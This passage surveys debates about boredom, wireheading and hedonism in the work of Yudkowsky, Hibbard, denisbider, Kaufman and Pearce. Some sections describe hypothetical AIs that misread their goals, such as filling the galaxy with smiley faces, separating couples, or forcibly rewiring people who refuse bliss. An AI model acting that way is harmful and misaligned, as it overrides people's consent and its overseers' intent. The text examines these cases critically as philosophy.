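Yudkowsky did not want people to get bored with everything they repeat. Breathing is repetitive, but it supports more interesting activities and nobody can avoid it. At the other extreme, thinking is always the same kind of activity, yet it can lead almost anywhere. He imagined a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it watches its own code run and finds that it has been doing the same few operations all along. He was slightly afraid that understanding intelligence might make his own thinking boring to him in the same way. He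 thought a mind that could edit itself might reasonably exempt its own basic workings from boredom. He wanted novelty to come from the level between these extremes, where playing one stage of *Super Mario Brothers* forever ought to be boring even if the colours change slightly each time.

A natural objection is that any intelligent agent would need something like boredom, whatever its goals, because an agent that always repeats the best thing it knows will never find anything better. It has to divide its time between exploring new options and exploiting the best it has found. Yudkowsky replied that an ideal agent's solution to this problem would look nothing like human boredom.

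Suppose a mind has a million hours left and the best experience it knows is worth 100 points an hour. It can spend an hour searching for an experience worth 101, forgoing 100 points. If the chance of success is one in a thousand, a search gains about 1,000 points on average, because one extra point an hour adds up over a million hours, so the mind searches. Once it has found the easy improvements, the chance might fall to one in a hundred thousand. A search then gains about 10 points on average and still loses 100, so the mind stops looking and repeats the same hour for as long as it exists.

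Yudkowsky imagined an alien civilization that never got bored and played the most exciting level of the most exciting game it had ever found over and over, perhaps while unconscious machines searched for a better one. The aliens would be making no mistake by their own standards. If they also had no objection to their lives becoming simple, they might turn themselves into orgasmium. He argued that humans differ because evolution gave them boredom to make them explore, and they came to value novelty for its own sake.

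For the same reason, Yudkowsky would not edit out boredom. The edit would remove the only thing that made repeating the same experience unattractive, and the edited mind would never want boredom back. A reader observed that by the time people have done everything, they will probably also know how to delete boredom. A hedonist would consider the problem solved, but for Yudkowsky it means people will have to decide beforehand whether variety was valuable in itself or only a way of avoiding an unpleasant feeling.

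### Is boredom a value or a device for exploring?

One commenter argued that boredom was useful to any efficient searcher, and that Yudkowsky's example lacked it only because it assumed the search was over. He thought a civilization that explored as much as was useful would do perfectly well. Yudkowsky answered in a 2011 interview that the amount of exploration an ideal agent finds useful leads to a future that humans would consider worthless. They disagree only about what happens once searching stops leading to better experiences. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument there, because an agent that explores only to find better experiences would then have no reason to continue.

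But this shows only that useful exploration and a love of novelty are different things, not which one humans have. In a comment on the post, Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or his own. Hanson knew of many people who were happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year, and suspected that they bought new cars for status rather than to learn anything. Others replied that even these people don't eat the same meal every day or watch one film forever. Someone else compared people who happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who need each new *Final Fantasy*, and asked whether it would be fair for the second group to use far more of the universe's energy on their fun. The comments suggest that nearly everyone wants some variety but that people differ widely in how much.

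Boredom also fades. Someone who eats strawberries every six months may enjoy them about as much each time, and an AI could shorten the wait by erasing her memory of the last time. She would then never be bored, however often she repeated the experience. If she would still object to such a life when told about it in advance, she values something besides the absence of boredom.

Many people would object to a life consisting of one repeated moment, but their reasons are hard to separate. Such a life also contains no friendships that develop, no plans and no effect on anyone else. Someone might hate the idea for these reasons without minding the repetition. Yudkowsky's examples do not test boredom alone, because they do not keep everything else fixed. One commenter said he saw no reason not to become orgasmium once he had met his obligations to prevent suffering elsewhere. The evolutionary origin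 of boredom does not show that he is wrong.

Hedonists also face a puzzle about repeated experiences. A commenter recalled that Peer builds an experience that returns him to exactly the mental state in which it began. He realizes that he could run it forever or, with no loss, run it once and shut down. A hedonist who counts every moment of pleasure must disagree and say that a billion identical runs are a billion times as good as one. Anyone who agrees with Peer has no reason to want an AI to fill the universe with copies of a single perfect moment.

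### Two stories about happy futures

*Failed Utopia #4-2*, one of the posts listed in LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence*, is a short story about an AI that gets nearly everything right. A man wakes to find that a superintelligence has moved the men to Mars and the women to Venus, and given each person a companion designed to make them happy. He loves his wife and wants her back. The AI tells him it knows humanity would not have chosen this, but its maker did not program it to care.

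The man is not in pain, and he can expect to be happier with his new companion than he was before. A hedonist should therefore call the change an improvement, at least once the grief has passed. The story works as an argument only if the reader thinks he has lost something that his later happiness does not replace. It usefully supplements the electrode case because the man keeps an active mind and has a whole planet to explore, but the AI has taken away his marriage and his say in the matter.

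A few days later Yudkowsky began publishing *Three Worlds Collide*, an eight-part novella meant to illustrate some points about the nature of morality. In it, a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and regard this as the core of morality. The Super Happy People are far more advanced, live for pleasure and shared feeling, and find the suffering of both other species unbearable.

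The Super Happies propose that all three species change. Humans would lose physical pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, and would begin to eat infants of their own that had never been conscious, as a concession to Babyeater values. The Super Happies would adopt some human values in return, including art and humour. The Babyeaters refuse, and the Super Happies destroy their ship and prepare to change them by force. The proposal to humans is hard to dismiss because an adult who decides that pain makes her own life more meaningful may also let her children suffer before they can have any opinion about it.

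Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the Normal Ending, humanity accepts the change. In the True Ending, a crew member stuns the captain, and the ship blows up the star of an inhabited human system to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity. The system's fifteen billion inhabitants have less than four hours to evacuate. The pilot's last words are "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" In *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter before the endings, Yudkowsky had announced that the second ending would count as the true one only if a reader thought of it in time, and several readers proposed destroying the star.

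Readers disagreed over whether they should have. Some said that keeping one's identity mattered far more than getting art and jokes from aliens. One suggested a compromise in which pain would be off by default but adults could switch it on. Others would have taken the deal as offered. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, preferring the Normal Ending was one of the most common reactions, which undermined the author's intent.

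This doesn't show that readers favored a life without pain, because a reader might dislike the deal and still think it better than killing billions of people. Another might welcome the end of pain but refuse to let a stronger species impose it, or object only to the terms about infants. The story does separate ending suffering from giving up the rest of life, which discussions of wireheading usually treat as one question. The Super Happies offer to remove suffering while leaving people with lives to lead, and many readers who had no wish to become orgasmium found that offer acceptable.

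### Could all of it be felt without being real?

A hedonist can accept all of fun theory as advice about what makes people happy. Yudkowsky's list would then describe five kinds of pleasure, from the thrill of insight to the sense that one's actions matter, and a precise enough electrode could produce all of them at once.

In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky answered that the effort and the victory must be real as well as felt. He had said the same about scientific discovery, and the argument will persuade the same people here. Fun theory helps people who dislike wireheading but suspect that every other utopia would become tedious, though it adds no new refutation of hedonism.

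Much less depends on living in the physical world than Yudkowsky's talk of reality might suggest. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube in a simulation has really solved it, by her own effort, and understands why some positions are impossible. If other conscious people share the simulation, her friendships with them are real too, and what she does there can change their lives. She gets none of this from an electrode that only produces the feeling of insight, or from a simulation where she is alone among unconscious characters and the program lets her win. The components therefore exclude solitary bliss and rigged experience machines, but they permit a shared virtual world. They would also permit raising everyone's hedonic set point, as long as people kept doing things.

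### Purpose when machines do everything

Superintelligent AI would most threaten the part of a good future in which people's actions have consequences that matter. Yudkowsky recognized this difficulty in *31 Laws of Fun*, where he wrote that most people do not like being overshadowed and that powerful AIs should stay well away from human activities. He also thought that offering people a way around a challenge makes it feel less real, even if they always refuse the offer. These two points are hard to combine, because if the AI would solve a problem when asked, the people working on it know that they don't need to, and if it refuses, they know that it has left them the problem to keep them busy.

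In *David Udell's Shortform*, Udell argues that robots could leave someone an unexplored area of mathematics or an unresolved evil, but that this would defeat the purpose. Resolving the evil isn't practical benevolence if you had to ask for the danger to remain, and a discovery isn't pioneering if the AI had to avoid spoiling it for you. He concludes that pleasure is easy to supply in such a world and that being practically useful is one of the few things that remain hard.

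The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted much of his book *Deep Utopia* (2024) to this problem. He imagined a "solved world", in which technology can do everything better than people can. Losing paid work would be the smaller change, since people could fill their time with leisure. But much leisure also has a practical purpose. People go to the gym to be fit and study to know things. In a solved world, a pill or a direct change to the brain would achieve both, a condition Bostrom called "deep redundancy".

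Bostrom's defence of life in such a world begins with pleasure, which Yudkowsky had thought needed the least attention. Bostrom thought that its value could be enormous and that people looking for something nobler tend to pass over it too quickly. He then added rich experiences, such as appreciating beauty, and activities that people do for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes, as a golfer does when she decides to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. Other purposes come from other people and from traditions. If a woman wants her grandson to cook her birthday dinner himself, a robot cannot do it for him.

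Yudkowsky and Bostrom largely agree about what people might do all day. They differ more over how much would be missing from a life of enjoyment alone. Bostrom's golfer also shows that a challenge can remain a challenge when an easier way exists, because she never wanted to get the ball into the hole by just any means. A reader who returned to *High Challenge* in 2025 agreed with most of its conclusions but objected that games and work, despite having a few things in common, also have huge differences. He remarked that self-help books now discuss challenge and the value of the journey.

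Udell's objection still applies to anyone who wants to be needed by strangers. Golf will not satisfy a doctor who wants to save people who would otherwise die, and a grandmother's dinner may not either. She can have what she wants only if some patients go without a cure that the AI could provide, and Yudkowsky had already said he would take the cure in that case.

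## Why did some argue that an AI should give everyone constant bliss?

Before 2010, the readers who argued with Yudkowsky about happiness mostly defended hedonism as a theory, and few said outright that an AI should wirehead everyone. Yudkowsky used a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as a published example of an AI designed to pursue happiness. Hibbard did not propose wireheading either, but at least one critic thought his machines would wirehead people anyway.

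### Machines that want people to be happy

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted future machines to feel unconditional love for all humans. He preferred this to rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he thought rules were always ambiguous and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into much more intelligent ones, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalized when people were unhappy.

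Yudkowsky later quoted this plan as coming from a peer-reviewed journal, although Hibbard called the piece a column. Hibbard did not suggest in it that machines should stimulate anyone's pleasure centres. He warned against giving a machine a single number to maximize, such as average human happiness, because the machine might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted machines to be like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it.

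In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied on the SL4 mailing list that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, so smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

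Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as a human would. Suppose a machine has learned from examples in which human smiles count as happiness, while dogs, cats and boats do not. It can easily distinguish a molecular smiley face, which was not among the examples, from a human smile, but human smiles also differ from one another. One rule that fits all the examples excludes the smiley face, and another includes it. Greater intelligence does not by itself make the machine adopt the rule its makers intended.

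The makers might not discover the mistake in time. Yudkowsky (2006) had pointed out six days earlier that a young AI cannot fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can do so, the smiley faces far outweigh its makers' frowns.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on Overcoming Bias in *Magical Categories* (2008), with a story, which he admitted might not be true, about army researchers who trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They trained it on half of their 200 photographs, and it classified the other half correctly. When the Pentagon tried it on other photographs, it did no better than chance. The network had learned to recognize the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

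He then supposed that Hibbard's machine did learn exactly what a human smile is. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that a machine could pass every test its makers gave it and still have learned the wrong idea of happiness, but not how likely this is. Grace later observed that programs trained on many photographs almost never leave the nose off a face, which is some evidence that learning programs often get such things right. But a machine that identified happiness with the feeling behind a smile, rather than the smile itself, might still wirehead people.

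Robin Lee Powell raised this possibility on the same mailing list. He thought a machine that read people's emotions accurately would find their pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that he did not mean this kind of happiness. He said most people would not think someone whose pleasure centres were permanently on was living a satisfied life. They would look for physical activity, friends, love, meaningful work and curious conversation. Hibbard (2005) had already said, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, that machines should value long-term life satisfaction over immediate pleasure.

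Powell suggested that the machine could find the "satisfaction centers" and leave those on instead. Hibbard asked why a machine that understood happiness as well as Powell did would do something Powell could see people would not want. Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, while the machine cared only about what makes them happy. Hibbard thought the machine would consider what people say, since speech is one way they express their emotions. This does not fully answer Powell, because a machine that can rewire a person's brain to make her smile can just as easily change what she says.

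Hibbard and Powell disagreed about what the machine would do, but both regarded permanently stimulated pleasure centres as a failure.

### The argument of *Welcome to Heaven*

On 25 January 2010, denisbider argued that it would be a success. He had noticed that people discussing friendly AI shied away from wireheading, usually with no better explanation than that it clearly isn't what we want. This was not clear to him. He could think of three main kinds of meaning in life, which were exploring the complexity that exists, creating more of it, and pleasure. His argument in *Welcome to Heaven* can be set out like this:

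1. Exploration and creation benefit us through the enjoyment they bring.
2. An AI that can rewire brains can produce this enjoyment directly, without any exploring or creating.
3. Direct stimulation uses less energy than any other way of producing enjoyment.
4. The right act is the one that produces the greatest total enjoyment.
5. If people object to permanent bliss, the AI can change their preferences so that they want it.
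6. Therefore, the AI should use all available resources to create as many beings as possible and keep every one of them in a state of permanent and ultimate enjoyment.

In denisbider's view, the bliss could be the enjoyment of discovery or of making something, rather than anything like an orgasm or a drug high, as long as the AI produced it directly. He expected utilitarians to agree if they believed in "shut up and multiply", a LessWrong slogan meaning that people should trust the arithmetic when large numbers are at stake, even if the answer feels wrong.

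Yudkowsky had rejected premise 1 when he refused Stock's pill, and denisbider asserted it without arguing for it. Premise 2 follows fairly naturally if enjoyment is a brain process and the AI can control brains completely. Premise 3 is a reasonable guess about engineering, since a mind that does nothing needs no laboratory or landscape, and perhaps no body.

A utilitarian who cares only about enjoyment could still reject premise 4. She might want to make existing people as happy as possible without wanting there to be more of them. She would then have no reason to convert every star into minds, although she might still want to wirehead everyone already alive. Premise 5 is about what the AI could do, not whether doing it would be right. It matters to the argument only because it removes one harm, the distress of people who would otherwise go on objecting.

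### What the arithmetic requires

A hypothetical example shows how much the argument depends on energy use. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of energy. Keeping one mind in constant bliss uses 1 unit and yields 10 hedons, while a rich human life, with friends, projects and occasional disappointments, uses 10 units and yields 8 hedons.

If the AI devotes all its resources to bliss, it can support 1,000 minds at 10 hedons each, for a total of 10,000 hedons. The same resources would support only 100 people living rich lives at 8 hedons each, for a total of 800. Bliss therefore produces more than twelve times as many hedons, mostly because it supports more minds. If the AI raised the hedonic set point of everyone living a rich life to 10 hedons, as David Pearce's programme would, their total would rise only to 1,000.

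For the two futures to be equally good, each rich life would have to be worth 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 hedons. Its pleasure accounts for 8 of these, so it would have to contain other goods worth 92. Yudkowsky and denisbider could accept every figure in the example and still disagree about whether such goods exist. For denisbider, the 8 hedons already include all the value of friendship and discovery. Anyone who also values them for their own sake can add that value without double counting, because the 8 hedons measure only how they feel.

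These other goods must also be worth a great deal, and more as the AI becomes more efficient. If it learned to run a blissful mind on a tenth of a unit, it could support 10,000 of them, and each rich life would then need other goods worth 992 hedons. Someone who adds values together and limits what a human life is worth will eventually have to prefer the bliss, as in Wei Dai's example of values that level off. She can avoid this by denying that pleasure has much value in a mind that contains nothing else, or by refusing to add up value across more and more minds.

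In the same example, the AI could leave some people alone and still produce only about 9% less than the maximum. If it set aside 100 units for ten rich lives and spent the other 900 on bliss, the total would be 80 + 9,000 = 9,080 hedons. With the resources of a whole galaxy, sparing everyone now alive would reduce the total by only a minute fraction. denisbider rejected even this. He called the objectors' complaint "tough luck" and wrote that giving them an environment to play in would consume precious resources that could keep more creatures in bliss.

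Other members wanted to make sure an AI would preserve much simpler pleasures. *Natural wireheadings*, a post on LessWrong, formally asks whoever builds a friendly AI to make sure the post's author can always enjoy things like sex, food and the feeling of relief, even if they involve no challenge. By denisbider's reasoning, the AI should refuse, because it could use less energy by producing the same pleasures without the food or the sex.

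### An emotion suited to a dangerous world

Most people dislike the idea of giving everyone constant bliss, even if the arithmetic favours it. denisbider suggested that their aversion consisted of "cached emotions". A computer caches earlier results so that it doesn't have to work them out again, but those results can become out of date. LessWrong writers had borrowed the word for opinions that people repeat without rethinking them.

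denisbider argued that people today have to explore and create constantly or suffer the consequences of failing to master their environment. A farmer who spends the spring in a blissful stupor has nothing to eat in winter, so distrusting easy pleasure protects people. But a friendly AI would master the environment for everyone and keep them safe for as long as the universe lasted. Pleasure would then no longer be dangerous, and people would have no reason to avoid it. He said he could hardly tell this future apart from the Christian Heaven, where Christians very much want to go.

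This explanation plausibly accounts for part of the aversion. People object to heroin largely because it ruins health, work and families, and someone who hears "wireheading" may think of an addict before she thinks of anything an AI could do. If those harms were her only reason for objecting, learning that the AI had removed them should change her mind.

But many people on LessWrong already knew that the imagined AI would keep everyone safe, and they still objected. Yudkowsky had accepted that Stock's pill might be more fun than science, and his reason for refusing it was not that he would be unable to feed himself. denisbider could answer that understanding a thought experiment does not switch off a person's emotions. That may be true, but it makes his explanation hard to test, since he could then dismiss any objection that survives reflection as another cached emotion.

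The explanation also casts doubt on more than he intended. People probably enjoy friendship because friends helped their ancestors survive, and pleasure because it guided those ancestors towards food and mates. If an AI can now provide for everyone, none of these feelings has its old use. A hedonist who dismisses the aversion to wireheading because it has outlived its purpose therefore needs some other reason not to dismiss the attraction to pleasure too. She might say that anyone who feels pleasure can tell directly that it is good, but her opponent can reply that friendship and discovery also seem good in themselves to the people who have them.

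### A very large integer

One complaint in the thread was that being a wirehead would be like being a very large integer. A computer could store an enormous number under the label "happiness", and nobody would think the number had a good life. If an AI removes a woman's plans, memories and friendships and maximizes her pleasure, there may be little left of her except the amount of pleasure.

Another commenter replied that if bliss is like a big positive integer, then extreme pain, injected directly into the brain, must be like a big negative one. Someone who thought of wireheads as integers should be roughly indifferent between bliss and pain. Hardly anyone is, so the comparison leaves out the important fact that a wirehead feels the pleasure. The comparison works only against an AI that counts a number in its memory as happiness when nobody feels it.

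The reply is less effective as a defence of *Welcome to Heaven*. A person who would give up anything to avoid the pain must agree that feelings matter, but Yudkowsky had never denied this. Such a person can think bliss is far better than agony and still think a life of nothing but bliss is much worse than her own.

One commenter told anyone who would refuse that "You will be gone", replaced by a being that did want to be a big integer and would make better use of the resources you had been consuming. The commenter added that both hedonistic and preference utilitarianism require this. It follows from hedonistic utilitarianism by the arithmetic above. It follows from preference utilitarianism only if the replacement's preferences count when the AI decides whether to create it. If they do, the AI should make as many beings as possible that want one thing very strongly and always have it, because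 such beings are about as satisfied as anything can be.

### The refusal to allow force

denisbider expected people to object, and he told them not to worry because they wouldn't feel bad for long. For many readers this was the worst part of the plan. rwallace's demand for informed consent, under the post that Sotala wrote in reply, applies to any rewiring of a brain, however pleasant the result. (Whether a person's later approval could justify the change is a separate question, which Sotala addressed in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*.)

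One defender of wireheading answered that refusing it was neurotic and that the AI would be right to fix the refuser, just as it would a depressed patient. But calling the refusal an illness assumes that bliss would be better for the refuser, which is what the comparison needs to prove. Depressed people usually suffer from their condition and would be glad to lose it, and doctors who treat them without consent normally claim that the illness has impaired their judgement. A woman who enjoys her life, understands what the electrode does and prefers to go on as she is has neither problem.

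Even if it is wrong to force bliss on people who refuse it, that is no reason to stop people who agree to it, and it doesn't show that those who refuse have chosen the better life. Hedonistic utilitarians cannot easily accept the objection to force, because they think consent matters only when it affects how people feel.

### Kaufman's holdouts

Kaufman worked through this difficulty in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*. His first reaction to wireheading was negative, but he wondered whether people look down on the pleasure of drugs only because drugs tend to damage their lives. If the joy he valued corresponded to some activity in the brain, an electrode ought to produce a purer and more intense version. He imagined wireheading as a retirement for the rich, who would save enough to pay for their care and then plug in. As the price fell, a charity that bought it for the poor might increase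 happiness more cheaply than the best existing charities could by reducing suffering.

Kaufman then supposed that most people worked for fifteen years and plugged in at thirty, while a few holdouts refused. If only happiness matters, a government should consider wiring up the holdouts by force, since the harm would be small compared with decades of intense pleasure. Kaufman found this repellent, even assuming the pleasure was perfectly genuine. He therefore considered satisfying people's preferences instead, which would protect the holdouts as long as only their current preferences counted.

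But this rule gave answers Kaufman disliked in other cases. A small child who shouts for a hot coal has a strong current preference for it, but an adult should still keep it from her. A fetus is too young to have a preference about its mother's heavy drinking, yet the drinking may harm the child it becomes. The rule also implied that death was much worse than he had thought, since many people strongly prefer not to die.

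The example of the child with the coal is the easiest of these to answer. She wants something bright and does not know that it burns, so an adult who stops her is protecting her from a factual mistake, whereas the holdouts know what they are refusing.

A commenter on LessWrong offered Kaufman a way to distinguish the case of the fetus as well. A child whose mother drinks while pregnant will almost certainly exist and have preferences that the drinking frustrates, whereas the contented wirehead will exist only if somebody forces the operation on the holdout. Leaving the holdout alone therefore frustrates nobody. The commenter thought that changing a person's preferences so radically was essentially killing her and replacing her with someone else. The true parallel to drinking while pregnant would be to make a person desperate for the electrode and then refuse to give it to her.

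This reply explains why the AI would not benefit the holdout, but the comparison with killing needs qualifying. Growing up also changes people's preferences beyond recognition, yet nobody thinks it kills the child and replaces her with someone else. The difference may be that she changes gradually, and partly for reasons she can follow at the time. If so, the objection applies fully to denisbider's sudden rewriting of preferences, but less clearly to a slow drift towards bliss that people choose for themselves.

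Kaufman considered treating the electrode's pleasure as a lesser kind, but saw no real reason to discount it. In the invented example above, each hedon of bliss would have to count for less than 8% of an ordinary hedon for the rich lives to be worth more. He also considered that value might be more complex than either happiness or preferences. He could not reconcile his intuitions with either theory, though he thought happiness came closer, and he took seriously the possibility that the theory was right and his intuitions were wrong.

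The preferences of people now alive might still matter for what happens to the rest of the universe. An AI could fill all the empty galaxies with new minds in constant bliss without forcing it on anyone who refused. Preference utilitarians can object on behalf of everyone who wants those galaxies to contain something else. Kaufman's concern for people who do not yet exist supports creating the blissful minds, because they could vastly outnumber the people alive today who might object.

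## Did the transhumanists who wanted to abolish suffering favour wireheading?

In 1995, fifteen years before *Welcome to Heaven*, David Pearce set out a plan for lifelong happiness in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he keeps on his website, HedWeb. He predicted that biotechnology would eliminate suffering over the next thousand years or so. He expected people after that to be far happier than anyone now alive, but still to work, make music and fall in love.

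### Ending suffering by changing its biology

Pearce believes that suffering is bad whoever feels it, so people should abolish it in every creature, including wild animals. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* presents him as a negative utilitarian, someone who puts reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness. *Negative utilitarianism*, a collection of quotations, shows the appeal of this view with a genie who offers to make one person's bliss grow faster and faster, on the condition that another person's agony also grows, though more slowly. A hedonistic utilitarian, who subtracts the agony from the bliss, has to accept, but a negative utilitarian can refuse. Pearce did not think his readers had to share his moral theory to support abolishing suffering. He wrote on HedWeb that they needed only to be free of malice.

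Pearce's case for using biotechnology rests on how moods work. Pain, anxiety and low spirits evolved because they helped animals pass on their genes. Feedback in the brain pulls people back towards their hedonic set point after both good and bad events, an effect psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Lottery winners and newlyweds get used to their luck, and Pearce thought most people would sometimes be bored or depressed even in the Garden of Eden. He told Philosophy Now that no improvement in people's surroundings could permanently change this. But a few people have unusually high set points without being manic, which suggests that a human brain can work well at a higher level of mood.

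Pearce therefore wanted to raise everyone's set point, mainly through their genes, with drugs for fine adjustment. An older abstract of the manifesto names nanotechnology and genetic engineering as the means. The current one, BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, lists newer tools such as genome editing and AI-assisted drug discovery, and describes the goal as "information-sensitive gradients of well-being". People would still feel better when things went well and worse when they went badly, but no experience would fall below hedonic zero, where it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

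### What Pearce said in defence of the electrode

In *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, Pearce complained that a rat pressing a lever until it dies has become the symbol of every attempt to engineer happiness. He wrote that people who stimulate their own brains do not behave like this, at least with present electrodes, and that only depressed or deeply unhappy subjects do it compulsively. He found it strange that even self-described utilitarians cite vague ethical constraints to keep electrodes from patients whose depression resists every other treatment. He also denied that wireheading would be tedious. People tire of food and sex, he argued, but the brain builds up no tolerance to pleasure itself, so wireheading seems monotonous only to people who have never experienced it. These arguments assume that the current produces pleasure and not only a craving for more current, a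 distinction Pearce acknowledged.

Yet he did not recommend the electrode as a way of life. He called drugs and electrodes "dirty and inelegant stopgaps", as medicine is for people who were not born healthy. In the manifesto he accepted that people might one day choose a lifetime of ecstasy about nothing in particular, and he considered that choice legitimate. But he described it as one option on "a very large menu" and worried that critics would mistake it for the whole programme because it is the easiest option to picture.

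Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, gave a more basic reason for preferring an alternative to wireheading. He argued that intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news, and that an electrode that rewards its user uniformly removes this difference in response. He also expected selection to work against wireheads because they would be poor at looking after themselves or anyone else, whereas people with varied moods could maintain a civilization indefinitely.

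### Adding eighty points to every mood

Suppose a violinist's moods range from −10 to +10. A quarrel with her sister leaves her at −6, and making up would bring her to +5, so she would gain 11 points by phoning to apologize. Engineers then add 80 to her every mood, so her range becomes +70 to +90. The quarrel now leaves her at +74, and making up would bring her to +85. She would still gain 11 points by phoning, although she feels far better during the quarrel than she used to on her best days. If the engineers instead fixed her mood at +90, she would feel the same whether she phoned or not.

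Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, a researcher who also wants to engineer happiness, describes a mathematical model that helps to explain the difference. In the model, which Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, takes from the psychologists Oravecz, Tuerlinckx and Vandekerckhove, moods wander at random but drift back towards a home base. Reduced to one dimension, it amounts to this:

change in mood = speed × (set point − current mood) + random disturbance

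If the violinist's set point is 0 and her mood moves one tenth of the way back to it each day, good news that lifts her to +8 leaves her at +7.2 the next day and about +6.5 the day after, ignoring further disturbances. With a set point of 80, the same news lifts her to +88, and she drifts back to +87.2 and then about +86.5. Pearce's programme would change only the set point in the equation.

The arithmetic shows that lifelong happiness and sensitivity to events are compatible in principle. But it assumes that only differences between moods guide behaviour, which may not be true of real brains. People judge changes in many quantities relative to the starting amount. Anyone can feel 100 grams placed in an empty hand, but hardly anyone notices 100 grams added to a 20-kilogram load. If moods work the same way, a person might barely notice a fall from +85 to +74. Pearce wrote that the dips need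 not be deep, but the brain would have to make finer distinctions to detect shallower ones.

Commenting on Anja's post in 2012, Pearce argued that raising people's hedonic set points could leave much, perhaps all, of their existing preferences intact. He also thought it would be easier than reconciling everyone's idealized wishes, which coherent extrapolated volition requires. Two years earlier, he had imagined a community of fanatical mathematicians who scorn pleasure and care only about beautiful theorems. He suggested that engineers could make their lives feel far more worthwhile without giving them any interests outside mathematics.

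This is the best reason for someone who rejects the electrode to accept a higher set point, but "much" is safer than "all", because adding a constant to every mood changes choices that affect how long a person lives. Suppose the violinist has about 10,000 days left and decides by adding up her moods. She is offered a climb that would raise her mood by 5 points for a day but has a one in 10,000 chance of killing her. If her average mood is +1, the risk lowers her expected total by 1 point, so she should go. If her average is +81, the same risk lowers it by 81 points, and she should stay at home. Pearce might welcome the change. He argued that misery endangers the whole species, because constitutively happy people would never think of building a weapon to kill everyone.

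### Is a raised set point wireheading too?

Of the 85 points the violinist enjoys after making up with her sister, engineers supplied 80. Most of her pleasure therefore comes from a change to her brain and not from events, which makes it wireheading in the narrow sense. Someone who objects to the electrode because its pleasure has nothing to do with the user's life has some reason to object here as well. (Pearce, for his part, disliked calling any pleasure counterfeit.)

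People who are cheerful by temperament were born with their high set points, and nobody thinks their happiness is fake or tells them to get rid of it. So the objection to wireheading cannot be only that it causes pleasure directly rather than through events. The more plausible objection is that the electrode replaces the rest of a person's life, which a higher set point need not do. By that standard, Pearce's programme is not wireheading, though it would become wireheading if engineers kept narrowing the range of moods until every moment felt the same.

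Some readers suspected that abolishing suffering would end in wireheading, and Pearce did not entirely reassure them. In HedWeb's *Objections*, he answered the worry that humanity might get stuck in a pleasant but mediocre state by pointing out that people can get stuck without biotechnology too, and that a flawed paradise would be much better than what exists now. He added that getting stuck in paradise was in a sense "precisely what some of us are after".

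### Would a hedonist have to convert the universe?

Pearce himself raised the hardest problem for stopping at gradients of bliss. If pleasure is what matters, a world whose moods range from +70 to +90 is worse than one that stays at +90, and a world of people is worse than the same matter arranged for bliss alone. He wrote in 2019 that classical utilitarianism, his term for the hedonistic kind, seems to require converting all accessible matter and energy into utilitronium, or orgasmium. Self-copying probes would spread it at nearly the speed of light through our galaxy and then the Local Supercluster. Utilitarians can't dismiss this prospect as remote, since their theory doesn't let them count pleasure for less merely because it comes later.

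Most people find this repellent, and Pearce thought one reason was fear of losing themselves. Someone whose baseline happiness rises still has her memories and most of her values, but a lump of undifferentiated bliss would not be her. Pearce was not sure that losing oneself mattered. He argued that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self during it. He asked whether it was so outrageous to regard the history of life as a stepping stone to cosmic bliss.

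Pearce's negative utilitarianism lets him avoid this problem, since a negative utilitarian's duties end once nobody suffers. He therefore suggested that classical utilitarianism might threaten intelligent life more than negative utilitarianism does. Critics usually say the reverse, because painlessly killing everyone would also end suffering. Pearce replied that only humans or their successors could ever relieve the suffering of wild animals. That gives a negative utilitarian a good reason to keep humanity alive until that suffering ends, but no reason to keep a happy civilization going afterwards.

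Pearce proposed a compromise for hedonists in which the probes could convert everything outside a small inhabited region into orgasmium, while the minds inside it lived on gradients of bliss. He thought most people who refused to become orgasmium would not care what happened elsewhere, just as they would not care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon.

The hedonist loses very little by the compromise, since the island would occupy a negligible share of the universe, but her opponents might lose a great deal. A person can be indifferent to one rock and still care whether other galaxies ever contain friendships and discoveries, as Yudkowsky did. In 2010 a LessWrong reader told Pearce that he needed to show either that maximizing the most valuable feelings would not lead to orgasmium, or that orgasmium would be good. The compromise shows neither. It might be a reasonable political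 settlement between people who disagree about value, but it gives a hedonist no moral reason to spare the island.

### Grief, drive and depth

Pearce worked hardest to answer the fear that happy people would stop doing things. He argued that raising the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, makes people more motivated and widens the range of activities they find rewarding. Drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor reduce motivation and the search for novelty. He therefore expected his descendants to be energetic high achievers, unlike the drugged citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

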